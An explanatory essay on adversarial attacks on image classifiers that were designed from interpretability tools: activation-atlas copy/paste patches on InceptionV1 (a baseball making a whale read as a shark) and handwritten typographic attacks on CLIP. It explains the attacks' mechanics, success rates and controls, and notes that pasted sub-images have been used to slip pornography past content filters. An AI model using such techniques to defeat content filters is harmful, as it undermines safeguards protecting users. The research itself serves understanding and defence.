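# Attacks people designed by looking at a network's features: activation-atlas patches and typographic attacks on CLIP

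## What feature pictures are, and the argument from picture to attack

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a list, such as "grey whale" or "toaster". In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the classifier they were studying classified the picture as a great white shark. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, classified the apple as an iPod.

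Both teams were mainly making pictures of what the parts of a network respond to, and the attacks came out of that work. If someone uses such a picture to design an attack and the attack works, that is some evidence that the picture is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how people make these pictures and what else could explain the attack's success.

### From pixels to a class

The classifier in the baseball case is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, which won the classification task of the 2014 competition on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and a series of layers transforms them. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds them up and, in a network like this one, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training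 adjusts the weights over many labelled photographs until the outputs mostly match the labels, and nobody decides in advance what a given neuron will respond to.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it runs the same neurons on every overlapping patch of the layer below. Each layer therefore has a vector of activations, a list of perhaps 512 numbers, for each position in the image. Carter and colleagues found textures and simple patterns in the early layers. The middle layers have features that many classes share, such as eyes, leaves and water, and the last layers have features close to the classes themselves.

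After the last of these layers the network computes one score per class, the logit, and this step is linear. If $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, averaged over positions, the logit of class $c$ is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_i w_{c,i}\,h_i$$

where the weights $w_{c,i}$ and the constant $b_c$ come from training. Neuron $i$ contributes exactly $w_{c,i}h_i$ to the class. For a neuron in an earlier layer there is more arithmetic in between, and researchers can only estimate the contribution; they call the estimate attribution. A final step, the softmax, converts logits into probabilities:

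$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Because the probabilities sum to one, a class's probability can rise without any change in its own logit if the logits of other classes fall. An object pasted over a whale might therefore change the predicted class just by hiding the whale. CLIP computes its class scores differently, by comparing the image with pieces of text, but the layers before that step work the same way.

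### Two ways of looking at a feature

A person can learn little from a bare list of activations. What researchers want to know is the feature, meaning the property of the input that a neuron responds to, or that a direction responds to (a direction is a weighted combination of neurons). One way to find out is to build an image that produces a strong response. This is feature visualisation, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, give the standard account of it. The procedure starts from random noise, computes how a small change in each pixel would alter the activation, nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats; their own images took 2,560 steps. With two common safeguards written in, the objective is

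$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_t\big[a(t(x))\big] - \lambda R(x)$$

Here $a$ is the activation of the chosen neuron, $t$ is a small random shift, rotation or rescaling, $R$ is a penalty on noisy images, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Replacing $a$ with a class logit gives a picture of a class. Olah and colleagues got better pictures from logits than from probabilities. The usual explanation, as noted above, is that the easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

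Without the safeguards, which researchers call regularisation, maximising a neuron's activation produces mostly high-frequency noise that resembles nothing in a photograph but still makes the neuron respond strongly. Olah and colleagues do not claim to fully understand why, but part of the cause seems to be the operations that shrink the grid between layers. These leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, the list of pixel-by-pixel effects that the procedure follows. They also regard the noise images as close relatives of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a network err. So a feature picture made without regularisation is nearly an attack, though nobody could read it.

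Every regulariser has drawbacks and partly determines what the feature picture looks like. Penalising high frequencies removes noise but also discourages real edges. Requiring the image to still activate the feature after small shifts and rotations works well, especially together with a high-frequency penalty. Adding a second model that has learned what natural images look like produces the most photorealistic pictures, but makes it hard to know which parts come from the network under study and which from the second model.

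The other way of looking is to search through real photographs and keep those that activate the neuron most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write this as

$$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \; \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of images that the network did not train on, $\phi(x)$ is the vector of activations in a layer, and $e_i$ picks out neuron $i$. The winners are the neuron's dataset examples. They are always real images, and a researcher can also look at photographs that activate the neuron only weakly. Their weakness is correlation. If every top photograph shows a dog on grass, the neuron may respond to dogs or to grass, and more photographs of the same sort will not settle it. Optimisation can, since it adds only what raises the activation.

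Optimisation has the opposite fault, because it usually returns a single extreme image, while a neuron may respond to several things. One InceptionV1 neuron in *Feature Visualization* looked like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several pictures that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the common element turned out to be fur texture. The dataset examples supported this, and included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars.

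Szegedy and colleagues collected the top photographs for random directions in a layer and found them about as coherent as those for single neurons. Olah and colleagues found random directions interpretable less often than neurons, but still often. A shared theme among a neuron's top images is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that neuron as a working part.

### Four kinds of attack

The oldest kind changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Given an image $x$ and a wrong class $l$, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ output $l$:

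$$\min \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \;\; x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

They used this method to make AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich", with changes a viewer can hardly see. Random noise is far less damaging. In their tests on handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% under noise heavy enough to make the digits almost unreadable, but computed changes with well under a tenth of the noise's spread reduced accuracy to zero.

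Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to one step, $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$, where $J$ is the error that training minimises. Each pixel value moves up or down by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$, whichever increases the error. Their explanation is that small changes add up. If a neuron has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the total shift is $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even when $\epsilon$ is fixed. On GoogLeNet, the network in the baseball case, a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to alter the predicted class.

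An adversarial perturbation looks like static to a person, but *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows that averaging the perturbations several networks produce for one photograph of a tree frog brings out frog-like shapes. Even so, no one could draw such a pattern by hand.

An adversarial patch gives up on being invisible. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, computed a sticker that works in any scene, by solving

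$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

where $A$ rotates or rescales the patch $p$ by $t$ and places it at location $l$ in image $x$, and $\hat y$ is the class the attacker wants. The family resemblance to feature visualisation is plain, with a class probability in place of a neuron's activation and no requirement that a person recognise the result. In their demonstration the classifier VGG16 reported "banana" with 97% confidence for a photograph of a banana on a table, and "toaster" with 99% once the printed sticker lay beside it. Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits the task itself. A photograph may contain many things but has only one correct label, so training rewards a network for finding the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object.

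Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, define a copy/paste attack as inserting one natural image into another to cause an unexpected misclassification, and the baseball is an example. They note that people have already used inserted sub-images to get pornographic pictures past content filters.

Controls in two papers suggest that pasting in just any conspicuous object isn't enough. Brown and colleagues pasted in a picture of a real toaster and found it a poor way to get the answer "toaster". Casper and colleagues, using another network, resized photographs of the target class and pasted them in as patches, and the average confidence in that class was 0.0024. Since pictures of the target class had so little effect, we need to explain why a baseball can produce the answer "great white shark". Carter and colleagues acknowledge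 that adversarial patches work much more reliably than their own. They were interested in their attack because people had designed it from an understanding of the model.

A typographic attack adds writing to the image. According to Goh and colleagues, it works only on models with multimodal neurons, which respond to a concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. The attack requires no programming, only pen and paper, according to OpenAI's summary of its research, *multimodal neurons*.

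Finding an attack and carrying it out can require quite different things, and access to the model's weights matters mostly for the finding.

| Attack | What it takes to find one | What it takes to carry one out |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible pixel change | Gradients, hence the weights of the model or of a stand-in | A computer; impossible by hand |
| Adversarial patch | Usually gradients, from the model or from similar ones | A colour printer |
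| Copy/paste | Knowing which object to paste; Carter and colleagues used the model's activations and gradients | A photograph of the object |
| Typographic | Knowing that the model responds to writing, and a word to try | A pen and a piece of paper |

The entries about gradients have exceptions. Pixel changes that Szegedy and colleagues computed on one digit classifier often fooled others, though the second network's error rate ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. Brown and colleagues computed patches on four networks and tried them on a fifth. They also tried a printed patch on a commercial phone app, where it had some effect, but only when it filled much of the picture. According to *PatchCleanser* (2021), a later method called PatchAttack uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to make patches without access to the model's internals.

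### The argument

Neither team sets out its reasoning as premises, but the route from picture to attack can be written as three:

(1) The picture shows what makes a feature respond.

(2) That response raises the score of a class.

(3) Something a person can photograph or write produces the response inside an ordinary image.

So adding that thing to an image changes the class.

As it stands the conclusion does not quite follow, because the premises give a direction and the conclusion needs an amount. Write $z$ for the logits of the untouched image and $\Delta z$ for the changes that the added object causes. The target class comes out on top only if, for every other class $k$,

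$$\Delta z_{\text{target}} - \Delta z_k > z_k - z_{\text{target}}$$

For the baseball attack to work, "great white shark" has to overtake "grey whale" and stay ahead of "baseball", whose score the ball also raises. But as Carter and colleagues enlarged the ball, "baseball" became the top answer.

Each premise can also fail on its own. The picture may be shaped too much by the regulariser, or show only one of several things the neuron responds to. A neuron may respond strongly but have almost no effect on the decision. An optimised image of something like red stitching also differs from a photograph of a baseball, so the real object may not produce the response at all.

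A successful attack doesn't establish the premises either, because the pasted object may have covered the evidence for the right class or worked through some property the designer never noticed. Casper and colleagues raise this worry about their own computed patches, which might work through hidden patterns instead of the features a person can describe. They argue that it is easy to come up with an interpretation, and that the test is whether it lets someone predict which natural objects will fool the network.

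Two further claims concern the method:

(4) The picture was needed to find the flaw.

(5) The procedure works elsewhere, on other classes and other models.

Claim (4) could be false even if the first three premises are true. A person who noticed that CLIP can read might think of labelling an apple without looking at a neuron. Goh and colleagues found some of their attack words by inspecting neurons and others by running through the names of ImageNet classes. Carter and colleagues say that their atlas, a map of feature pictures, revealed the patches before they knew to look for any, but that a different approach would probably be better for finding more. They are cautious about (5). They tested one model, and not every pair of classes they compared gave them a patch.

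## Activation atlases and the patches they suggested

A feature visualisation of one neuron shows very little of a network. A photograph usually activates many neurons in a layer at once, so combinations of neurons matter more than single ones. Carter and colleagues compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet, because someone who has seen only the 26 letters knows little about English words. Visualising the whole activation vector at each position of a photograph gives a grid of small pictures, but nobody can look through a million such grids. An activation atlas puts the common combinations from a whole layer onto one map.

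### Building the map

Carter and colleagues ran one million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through the network. From each photograph they kept the activation vector at a single random position, avoiding the edges, where the border of the image affects the values. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so they collected roughly 1,000 vectors per class.

They then reduced the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points close together. They drew a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors in each cell, and computed a feature visualisation of each average, a small picture they call an icon. Because an icon comes from an average, it doesn't correspond to any single neuron or photograph. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a code notebook that reproduces the method on a smaller scale, sorts 100,000 vectors into a 20-by-20 grid, an average of 250 per cell, and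 skips any cell with ten or fewer.

The visualisation step needed a change to the usual objective. Let $v$ be the average vector of a cell and $h_{x,y}$ the vector that the image under construction produces at position $(x,y)$. The ordinary choice is to maximise the dot product $h_{x,y}\cdot v$, which equals the two lengths multiplied together and then by the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between the vectors. An image can score well on this by producing a very long vector that points some way off from $v$. Carter and colleagues multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine:

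$$\frac{(h_{x,y}\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h_{x,y}\|\,\|v\|)^{n}} = (h_{x,y}\cdot v)\,\cos^{n}\theta$$

As an invented example, let $v$ have length 1. Image A produces a vector of length 10 at 60 degrees to $v$, and image B produces one of length 4 in the same direction as $v$. The dot products are 5 and 4, so A scores higher under the ordinary objective. With $n = 4$, the value in the notebook, A's score falls to $5 \times 0.5^4 \approx 0.31$ and B's stays at 4. This matters for an atlas because each cell represents a particular mixture of neurons, and an image that strongly excited only part of the mixture would misrepresent it.

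They also got better pictures by first whitening the activation space, which means rescaling it so that activations spread equally in all directions. They say they do not yet fully understand why this helps.

### Which class a vector supports

An icon on its own gives no information about what the network does with the activation. For that Carter and colleagues compute an attribution for every vector and every class $c$:

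$$A_c = h_{x,y}\cdot\nabla_{h_{x,y}}\,\text{logit}_c$$

Here each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the logit of class $c$ rises with one neuron's activation. The formula multiplies each neuron's activation by its rate and adds up the products. If a neuron has an activation of 3 and the logit for "wok" rises by 0.2 per unit of activation, the neuron adds 0.6 to the attribution for "wok" (these numbers are also invented).

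This is exact at mixed5b, the last layer before the logits. At earlier layers it is a linear approximation, which assumes that the rate measured at the current activation would stay the same down to zero. The rate can change because the layers between there and the logits set negative values to zero, and their pooling steps keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood. Carter and colleagues compute the gradient with a smoothed version of the pooling step, which reduces noise. They describe the linear approximation as a simple approach to a problem with no clear answer.

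A cell's attribution to a class is the average over the vectors in the cell, and each icon is labeled with the class that has the highest average. These labels are fairly arbitrary in early layers, where a texture without its surroundings is little evidence for any class. The averages also have a limitation that particularly affects attacks, because they cover only the contexts in which the activation appeared in ImageNet, which presumably don't include a baseball floating in the sea.

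In the atlas of mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network, one side shows animal heads, then fur and animals' backs, then legs on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, then beaches and water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions. Many icons support classes they do not depict. The water icons contain no animals but support "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus". ImageNet has very few classes for people, and the icons of people support "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". So the network relies a good deal on things that merely accompany the labeled object.

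### Narrowing the map to two classes

An atlas of a whole layer contains too much detail to show easily how the network arrives at one class, so Carter and colleagues tried making icons fainter the less they contributed to a chosen class. For "fireboat" at the layer mixed4d, mostly windows, cranes and water remained visible. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", and the water and the buildings in the background separate the two classes.

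A class activation atlas keeps only the vectors relevant to one class and discards the rest before making the layout. The researchers mostly used t-SNE, an older layout algorithm, because it gave better results than UMAP on the sparser data. They filtered the vectors by rank or by magnitude. Filtering by rank keeps a vector only if the chosen class is the one it supports most. For "snorkel", this leaves open sea, underwater scenes and colourful masks. Filtering by magnitude keeps any vector that contributes a lot to the class, even if it contributes more to another one, so it also includes the fish that swim around snorkellers.

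The choice of filter matters for finding attacks. The detector behind the baseball attack supports "baseball" more than any other class, so a filter by rank would have removed it from the atlas for "great white shark", but the other filter keeps it. The Google post announcing *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes the shark atlas as containing the expected water and triangular fins, and also something that looks like a baseball.

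The patches came from a plot that compares two classes. A vector's horizontal position is the difference between its attributions to the two classes, and t-SNE sets its vertical position so that similar vectors sit together. Icons at the far left favour one class, and icons at the far right favour the other. To design an attack, a person looks along the target class's edge for an icon of something that doesn't belong with that class, then finds a photograph of it.

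The horizontal axis shows an estimate of $\Delta z_{\text{target}} - \Delta z_k$, the left-hand side of the inequality in the previous section, for a single rival class $k$. It leaves out the other 998 classes, including the class of the pasted object.

### Snorkel to scuba diver

Snorkellers and scuba divers both appear in water, often with masks. When Carter and colleagues compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", they found clear tubes and some bird-like creatures on the "snorkel" side, and shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic on the "scuba diver" side. The metallic icon had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive".

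They think the network uses its steam locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks, which are also metal cylinders. When they pasted a picture of something that resembled the icon into an ImageNet photograph labelled "snorkel", the classification changed to "scuba diver".

They call this kind of detector a multi-use feature, since it reacts to very different things that look alike. "Detector" is a slightly loose word, because the atlas displays an average of many activation vectors. They claim that locomotives and air tanks produce activation vectors that point in a similar direction, which can happen without a single neuron that responds to both.

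### Grey whale to great white shark

The comparison between "grey whale" and "great white shark" turned up a similar oddity. One detector for the shark seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. In the mixed5b atlas for "great white shark", the detector's icon also had attribution to many kinds of ball, with "baseball" ranked first. This suggested a baseball patch, which made the model classify the image as "great white shark" when the ball was small and "baseball" when it was large.

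A feature that supports "baseball" more than "shark" can still produce the answer "shark", because in a photograph of a whale "shark" starts with a much higher logit than "baseball". As an example with invented numbers, suppose the ball acts through one feature, whose activation $h$ grows with the size of the ball. The feature has a weight of 0 for "grey whale", 1 for "great white shark" and 3 for "baseball". Without the ball, the three classes have logits of 10, 9 and 2.

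| Invented example | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ball, $h = 0$ | 10 | 9 | 2 | Grey whale |
| Small ball, $h = 2$ | 10 | 11 | 8 | Great white shark |
| Large ball, $h = 5$ | 10 | 14 | 17 | Baseball |

If these were the only classes, the softmax would give "great white shark" about 70% in the second row and "baseball" about 95% in the third. The baseball logit rises three times as fast as the shark logit but starts seven points behind it. "Shark" passes "whale" at $h = 1$ and "baseball" passes "shark" at $h = 3.5$, so the attack works for any ball between those sizes. In general, with starting logits $z$ and weights $w$ for the source, the target and the pasted object, and with the weights in increasing order as here, the target comes out on top when

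$$\frac{z_{\text{source}} - z_{\text{target}}}{w_{\text{target}} - w_{\text{source}}} \;<\; h \;<\; \frac{z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{object}}}{w_{\text{object}} - w_{\text{target}}}$$

This window can be empty. If "shark" had started at 4 instead of 9, "baseball" would have passed "shark" at $h = 1$, before "shark" could catch up with "whale" at $h = 6$, and no size of ball would have made the classifier answer "shark". So the same patch should work on some whale photographs and fail on others, depending on how high the classifier scores "shark" before the patch is added.

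Besides raising one feature, a real baseball covers part of the picture, which may lower the whale's score. Its other properties, such as its round outline, probably support "baseball" and do nothing for "shark", which would make the window narrower. But the order of the two weights in the example comes from the network, since the attributions at mixed5b are exact and the detector's highest one was to "baseball".

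### Frying pan to wok

Most of the differences between frying pans and woks on the comparison plot are unsurprising. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, a post by two of the co-authors, describes the frying pans as more squarish and the woks as rounder and deeper. The food also differed. The wok side had something like noodles, with a strong attribution to "carbonara", another of the 1,000 classes. Carter and colleagues put an inset of noodles into a photograph labelled "frying pan".

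This patch lowered the original class's score less than the others had. The researchers say this makes sense because the noodle icons sat closer to the centre of the plot, and so had a smaller difference in attribution between the two classes. This is modest support for the method, since the plot seems to have been some guide to how strong an attack would be as well as which object to try. However, three cases are too few to establish a relation between position and strength.

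They suspect that noodles make the network more likely to predict "wok" because the training set contained more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans, but they give no count.

### Two different errors

The noodles and the baseball both change the class, but for different reasons. The network appears to detect the noodles correctly, but it treats them as evidence for a wok because it has learned that the two occur together. That holds in photographs like those in the training set, but not in a kitchen where somebody cooks noodles in a frying pan. OpenAI calls this "correlated, but not causal" and regards it as structurally similar to fairness and bias problems, where a model also relies on something that tends to accompany the right answer.

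The classifier confuses sharks and baseballs because these unrelated objects produce similar activations in the layer, not because they appear together in ImageNet. This causes very few errors on ordinary photographs, because the rest of the picture nearly always shows whether the object is a shark or a ball.

A single comparison can show both a learned co-occurrence and a multi-use feature. On the scuba diver's side of the first plot, the shark-like creatures are probably a co-occurrence, since divers and large fish appear in the same photographs, while the metal cylinder is a multi-use feature. We wouldn't always want to remove a learned co-occurrence. The network uses water as evidence for "starfish", which is the same kind of inference as its use of noodles, and people also infer from water in this way.

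The two errors should also need different repairs. Training on more photographs of noodles in frying pans would weaken the learned correlation. More photographs of whales and sharks would not obviously teach the network to separate teeth from stitching, because confusing the two in one layer causes almost no errors until someone pastes a baseball into a whale photograph. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) used an automated search to find working patches for all three of these class pairs. They make much the same distinction between failures caused by biased data and those caused by the learned representation.

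### Ten patches on a thousand photographs

A single whale photograph is weak evidence, because the experimenter can choose one that the network already came close to classifying as a shark. Carter and colleagues therefore collected ten patches for each of the three cases, including the one from the original example, and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet training images of the source class. The patches changed the top class to the target in about 40% of images, and in about 50% when they also used the best of the four corners and the most effective size.

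The lower figure is the fairer estimate of what a person could do with the atlas alone. To pick the best corner and size, an attacker has to try the variants on the model, and choosing the best of several attempts raises any success rate. The gain was only about ten percentage points, which suggests that placement was not the main obstacle.

OpenAI also reports that noodles in the corner of the image fool the model 45% of the time, and that some attacks on overloaded (multi-use) detectors succeed as often as 93% of the time. The overall average is much lower than 93%, so the patches must have varied a good deal, and some must have done rather badly. The 45% also suggests that the noodles did nearly as well as the rest on average, but OpenAI doesn't make clear whether that figure is only for the best noodle patch.

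These images and the ones used for the atlas were all training images. This matters less for an attack than for a measurement of accuracy. A network is usually more confident on photographs it trained on, so the patch has to change the output more to succeed, and its success rate on new photographs could well be somewhat higher.

Carter and colleagues compared each attack with a patch of random noise to check that the patches didn't work just by covering up the whale or the pan. Noise is the right control for this because it hides the same pixels without adding an object, but it doesn't test the explanation based on teeth and stitching. A plain white ball would have been a good test of that. If it changed the network's label from whale to shark as often as a baseball did, the stitching would not be what mattered. Other small objects would have been useful too, since many things floating in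 the water may make a whale look more like a shark to this network. Using ten patches per case makes it less likely that the result depended on a quirk of one baseball photograph, but all ten may share properties nobody considered.

Carter and colleagues stress that many icons have less effect than these or none at all, and some comparisons yielded no patch. A thousand classes make 499,500 pairs, of which they report three, without saying how many they looked at. The success rate of 2 in 5 therefore applies only to patches that a person had already judged promising. It doesn't measure how often an odd-looking icon leads to a working attack, which would be a better guide to how far to trust the pictures. Optimised adversarial patches are more reliable and don't need a person to select them by eye.

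### What an atlas leaves out

Carter and colleagues list several technical limits, and some of them bear directly on the search for attacks.

An atlas contains only a sample of activations, drawn from the chosen photographs, so the researcher needs enough photographs from the distribution they care about. "Activation Atlas" reports generally using a million activations and often finding 100,000 sufficient. Because the sample includes only one random position per photograph, it captures something small or rare, such as the inside of a shark's mouth, only when that position lands on it.

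The map also loses the compositional structure of the activations. A layer can combine a few hundred neurons in an enormous number of ways, and the atlas shows only the combinations that turned up, flattened into two dimensions. Carter and colleagues say that it therefore doesn't really help anyone think about new combinations of directions. A copy/paste attack is a new combination, with a baseball's activations at one position and a whale's at the others. The atlas showed the two parts separately. The researchers put them together themselves, guessing that the rest of the whale photograph would still support "shark" well enough.

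An activation atlas also depends on its settings. UMAP and t-SNE are both reasonable choices for the layout and can give different maps of the same data. The grid size is about as arbitrary as the width of the bars in a histogram, and a poor choice can hide an important feature inside an average. If the layout happened to put unrelated baseball and shark vectors in one cell, averaging them could also produce an icon that looks like a single feature with several uses. The baseball attack is some evidence against this in one case, because a real baseball did move the classification towards "shark".

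Carter and colleagues tried grouping the vectors with three clustering algorithms, k-means, spherical k-means and DBSCAN, so that each group would contain vectors that are close together in the original space. They found the resulting pictures "subjectively worse and less interpretable", and preferred the grid partly for that reason and partly because it lets a reader zoom in. Those are sensible reasons when people have to read the pictures, but a picture that is easier to interpret isn't necessarily more accurate.

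Atlases are also hard to compare. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of two layers, and Carter and colleagues say it is hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different models. To find out whether another classifier also confuses baseballs with sharks, someone could build a new atlas, which takes between several minutes and several hours, and search it by eye, or simply paste the baseball into an image and check how the classifier labels it.

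## Multimodal neurons in CLIP and typographic attacks

InceptionV1 learned from photographs that each had one of 1,000 labels, and writing in a photograph seldom helps predict its label. CLIP learned from captions, which presumably often repeat names and slogans that appear in the picture, so neurons that respond to written words would have made it easier to match images with captions. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the typographic attack. Goh and colleagues looked at the model's neurons to find out how writing in an image affects its classifications.

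### Matching pictures with captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe how they built CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, using 500,000 search queries. The list of queries started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They then trained two networks together, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding and a text encoder that does the same for text.

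OpenAI first trained a model to predict each caption word by word. This was slow because many captions suit the same picture. A simpler model that predicted which words the caption contained, ignoring their order, learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times as fast. Training the model only to match captions to pictures was a further four times as efficient.

This last method is contrastive training. It takes a batch of $N$ pairs and scores every image against every text. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ the embedding of text $j$, both rescaled to length 1, so that their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. The score is $s_{ij} = \alpha\, u_i \cdot v_j$, where training also sets the scale $\alpha$, and the error to minimise is

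$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The left-hand term is small when image $i$ scores higher with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch. The right-hand term is small when caption $i$ scores higher with its own image than with the other images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch has over a billion image-caption combinations, nearly all of them mismatched.

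This formula does not distinguish a match based on an object from one based on writing. If a photograph shows a shop and the caption gives the shop's name, the sign over the door is the best evidence that the two match.

To measure how well CLIP reads, Radford and colleagues turned sentences into images of black text on white, then trained a simple classifier on the activations of CLIP and other models to tell positive sentences from negative ones. Guessing would score about 50%. A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 55.5%, and the CLIP model that Goh and colleagues later studied scored 76.6%.

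That model is RN50x4, a convolutional network that uses about four times the computation of a ResNet-50. Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined, but had trouble getting feature visualisation to work on the largest ones and say the reasons are still unclear.

### Two ways to get a class

CLIP has no built-in list of classes. In zero-shot classification, someone writes a description of each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and the text encoder computes its embedding $v_c$. The logit of class $c$ for an image with embedding $u$ is then

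$$z_c = \alpha\, u \cdot v_c$$

This is a weighted sum, like the last step of InceptionV1, but the weights come from a piece of text. Adding "A photo of a" before the class name in that text raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging 80 such templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.2% on ImageNet without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs.

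Radford and colleagues capped the scale $\alpha$ at 100. At that value, raising the cosine for one class by 0.05 while the others stay the same multiplies the odds of that class against any other by $e^5$, or about 148. So when CLIP gives "iPod" a very high probability, the embedding may not have moved far.

The other method is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the image encoder's activations for labelled photographs. The image encoder stays fixed, and the text encoder is not used. With a linear probe, RN50x4 reached 78.2% on ImageNet.

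What we can learn from a successful attack depends on whether it targets zero-shot classification or a linear probe. In zero-shot classification, the class "iPod" is represented by text, and CLIP was trained to match images with text, so we would expect an image containing the word "iPod" to match that class to some extent. A linear probe learns its weights for "iPod" from photographs of iPods. If adding the written word to an image also raises the probe's "iPod" score, the image encoder's activations for the word and the object must have something in common.

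### Neurons for words, drawings and photographs

Multimodal neurons got their name from a comparison with neuroscience. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons in the human brain that each responded to one particular person. The best known responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

Goh and colleagues found a similar neuron for Spider-Man in the last convolutional layer of RN50x4. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in the costume, to comics and spider-themed icons, and to an image of the word "spider". For contrast, they show a person-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

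They examined neurons in this layer by making feature visualisations, collecting dataset examples, and turning English words into images to find which words activated each neuron most. The finance neuron, number 1330, responds to piggy banks, a row of dollar signs, and the words "price" and "cheap". Another neuron responds to waste containers and the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage", but also to necklaces, which have no obvious connection with the rest.

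The researchers checked a sample of 50 neurons from this layer to estimate how many a person could interpret. By their own judgement, 76% were interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each of which the researchers could identify, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%. The 76% is not the share of neurons that respond to writing, since a neuron that responds only to photographs of dogs would count as interpretable.

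For a few neurons, they looked at weak activations as well as strong ones. They collected about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees and sorted them by hand without seeing the activations. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images had to do with Trump. The neuron responds more weakly to people who worked with him, such as Mike Pence. Another neuron responds most strongly to the flags and names of East African countries. Dataset examples alone would not have shown that its medium activations, which are much more common, mostly reflect the ethnicity of the people in the picture.

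A multimodal neuron can respond to both a spider and the word "spider", which look nothing alike but share a meaning, or at least the captions that people write for them. The feature behind the baseball attack, by contrast, responded to stitching and to teeth because they look alike. CLIP also has neurons that seem to combine concepts because of a superficial similarity, such as one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues suspect that such concepts overlap in their spelling and then spread in different directions, but they haven't ruled out coincidence.

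The researchers found a neuron in CLIP that responds to "thank you", "merci", "danke" and "gracias", but they found no case where the model connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. CLIP can recognise Arabic or Chinese script and activate the neuron for the corresponding region. An attack in one of those scripts might therefore push the classification towards things associated with the region, but probably not towards the object the word names.

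A list of neurons doesn't cover everything the model represents. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood. The researchers never found a San Francisco neuron, and they suspect that a direction across many neurons or some more complicated structure encodes this. So an attack word could work even if examining individual neurons would not have suggested it.

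### Showing one side of a neuron at a time

For a neuron like the Spider-Man neuron, ordinary feature visualisation either mixes the costume, the spider and the word into nonsense or shows only one of them. Goh and colleagues use the term "facet" for each kind of image that a neuron responds to, and they developed faceted feature visualisation to show a chosen facet.

The method starts with a collection of images on a theme, such as faces, buildings or text. The researchers train a linear probe on activations in the lower layers to separate these images from ordinary photographs, which gives a vector of weights $w$. They then look for an image $x$ that maximises

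$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x)\odot\nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the vector of activations in the lower layer, $f$ computes the chosen neuron's activation from them, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

The product of activation and gradient is the attribution estimate from the activation atlas, applied to a neuron instead of a class. The second term is therefore large when the activations that drive the neuron are also typical of the theme.

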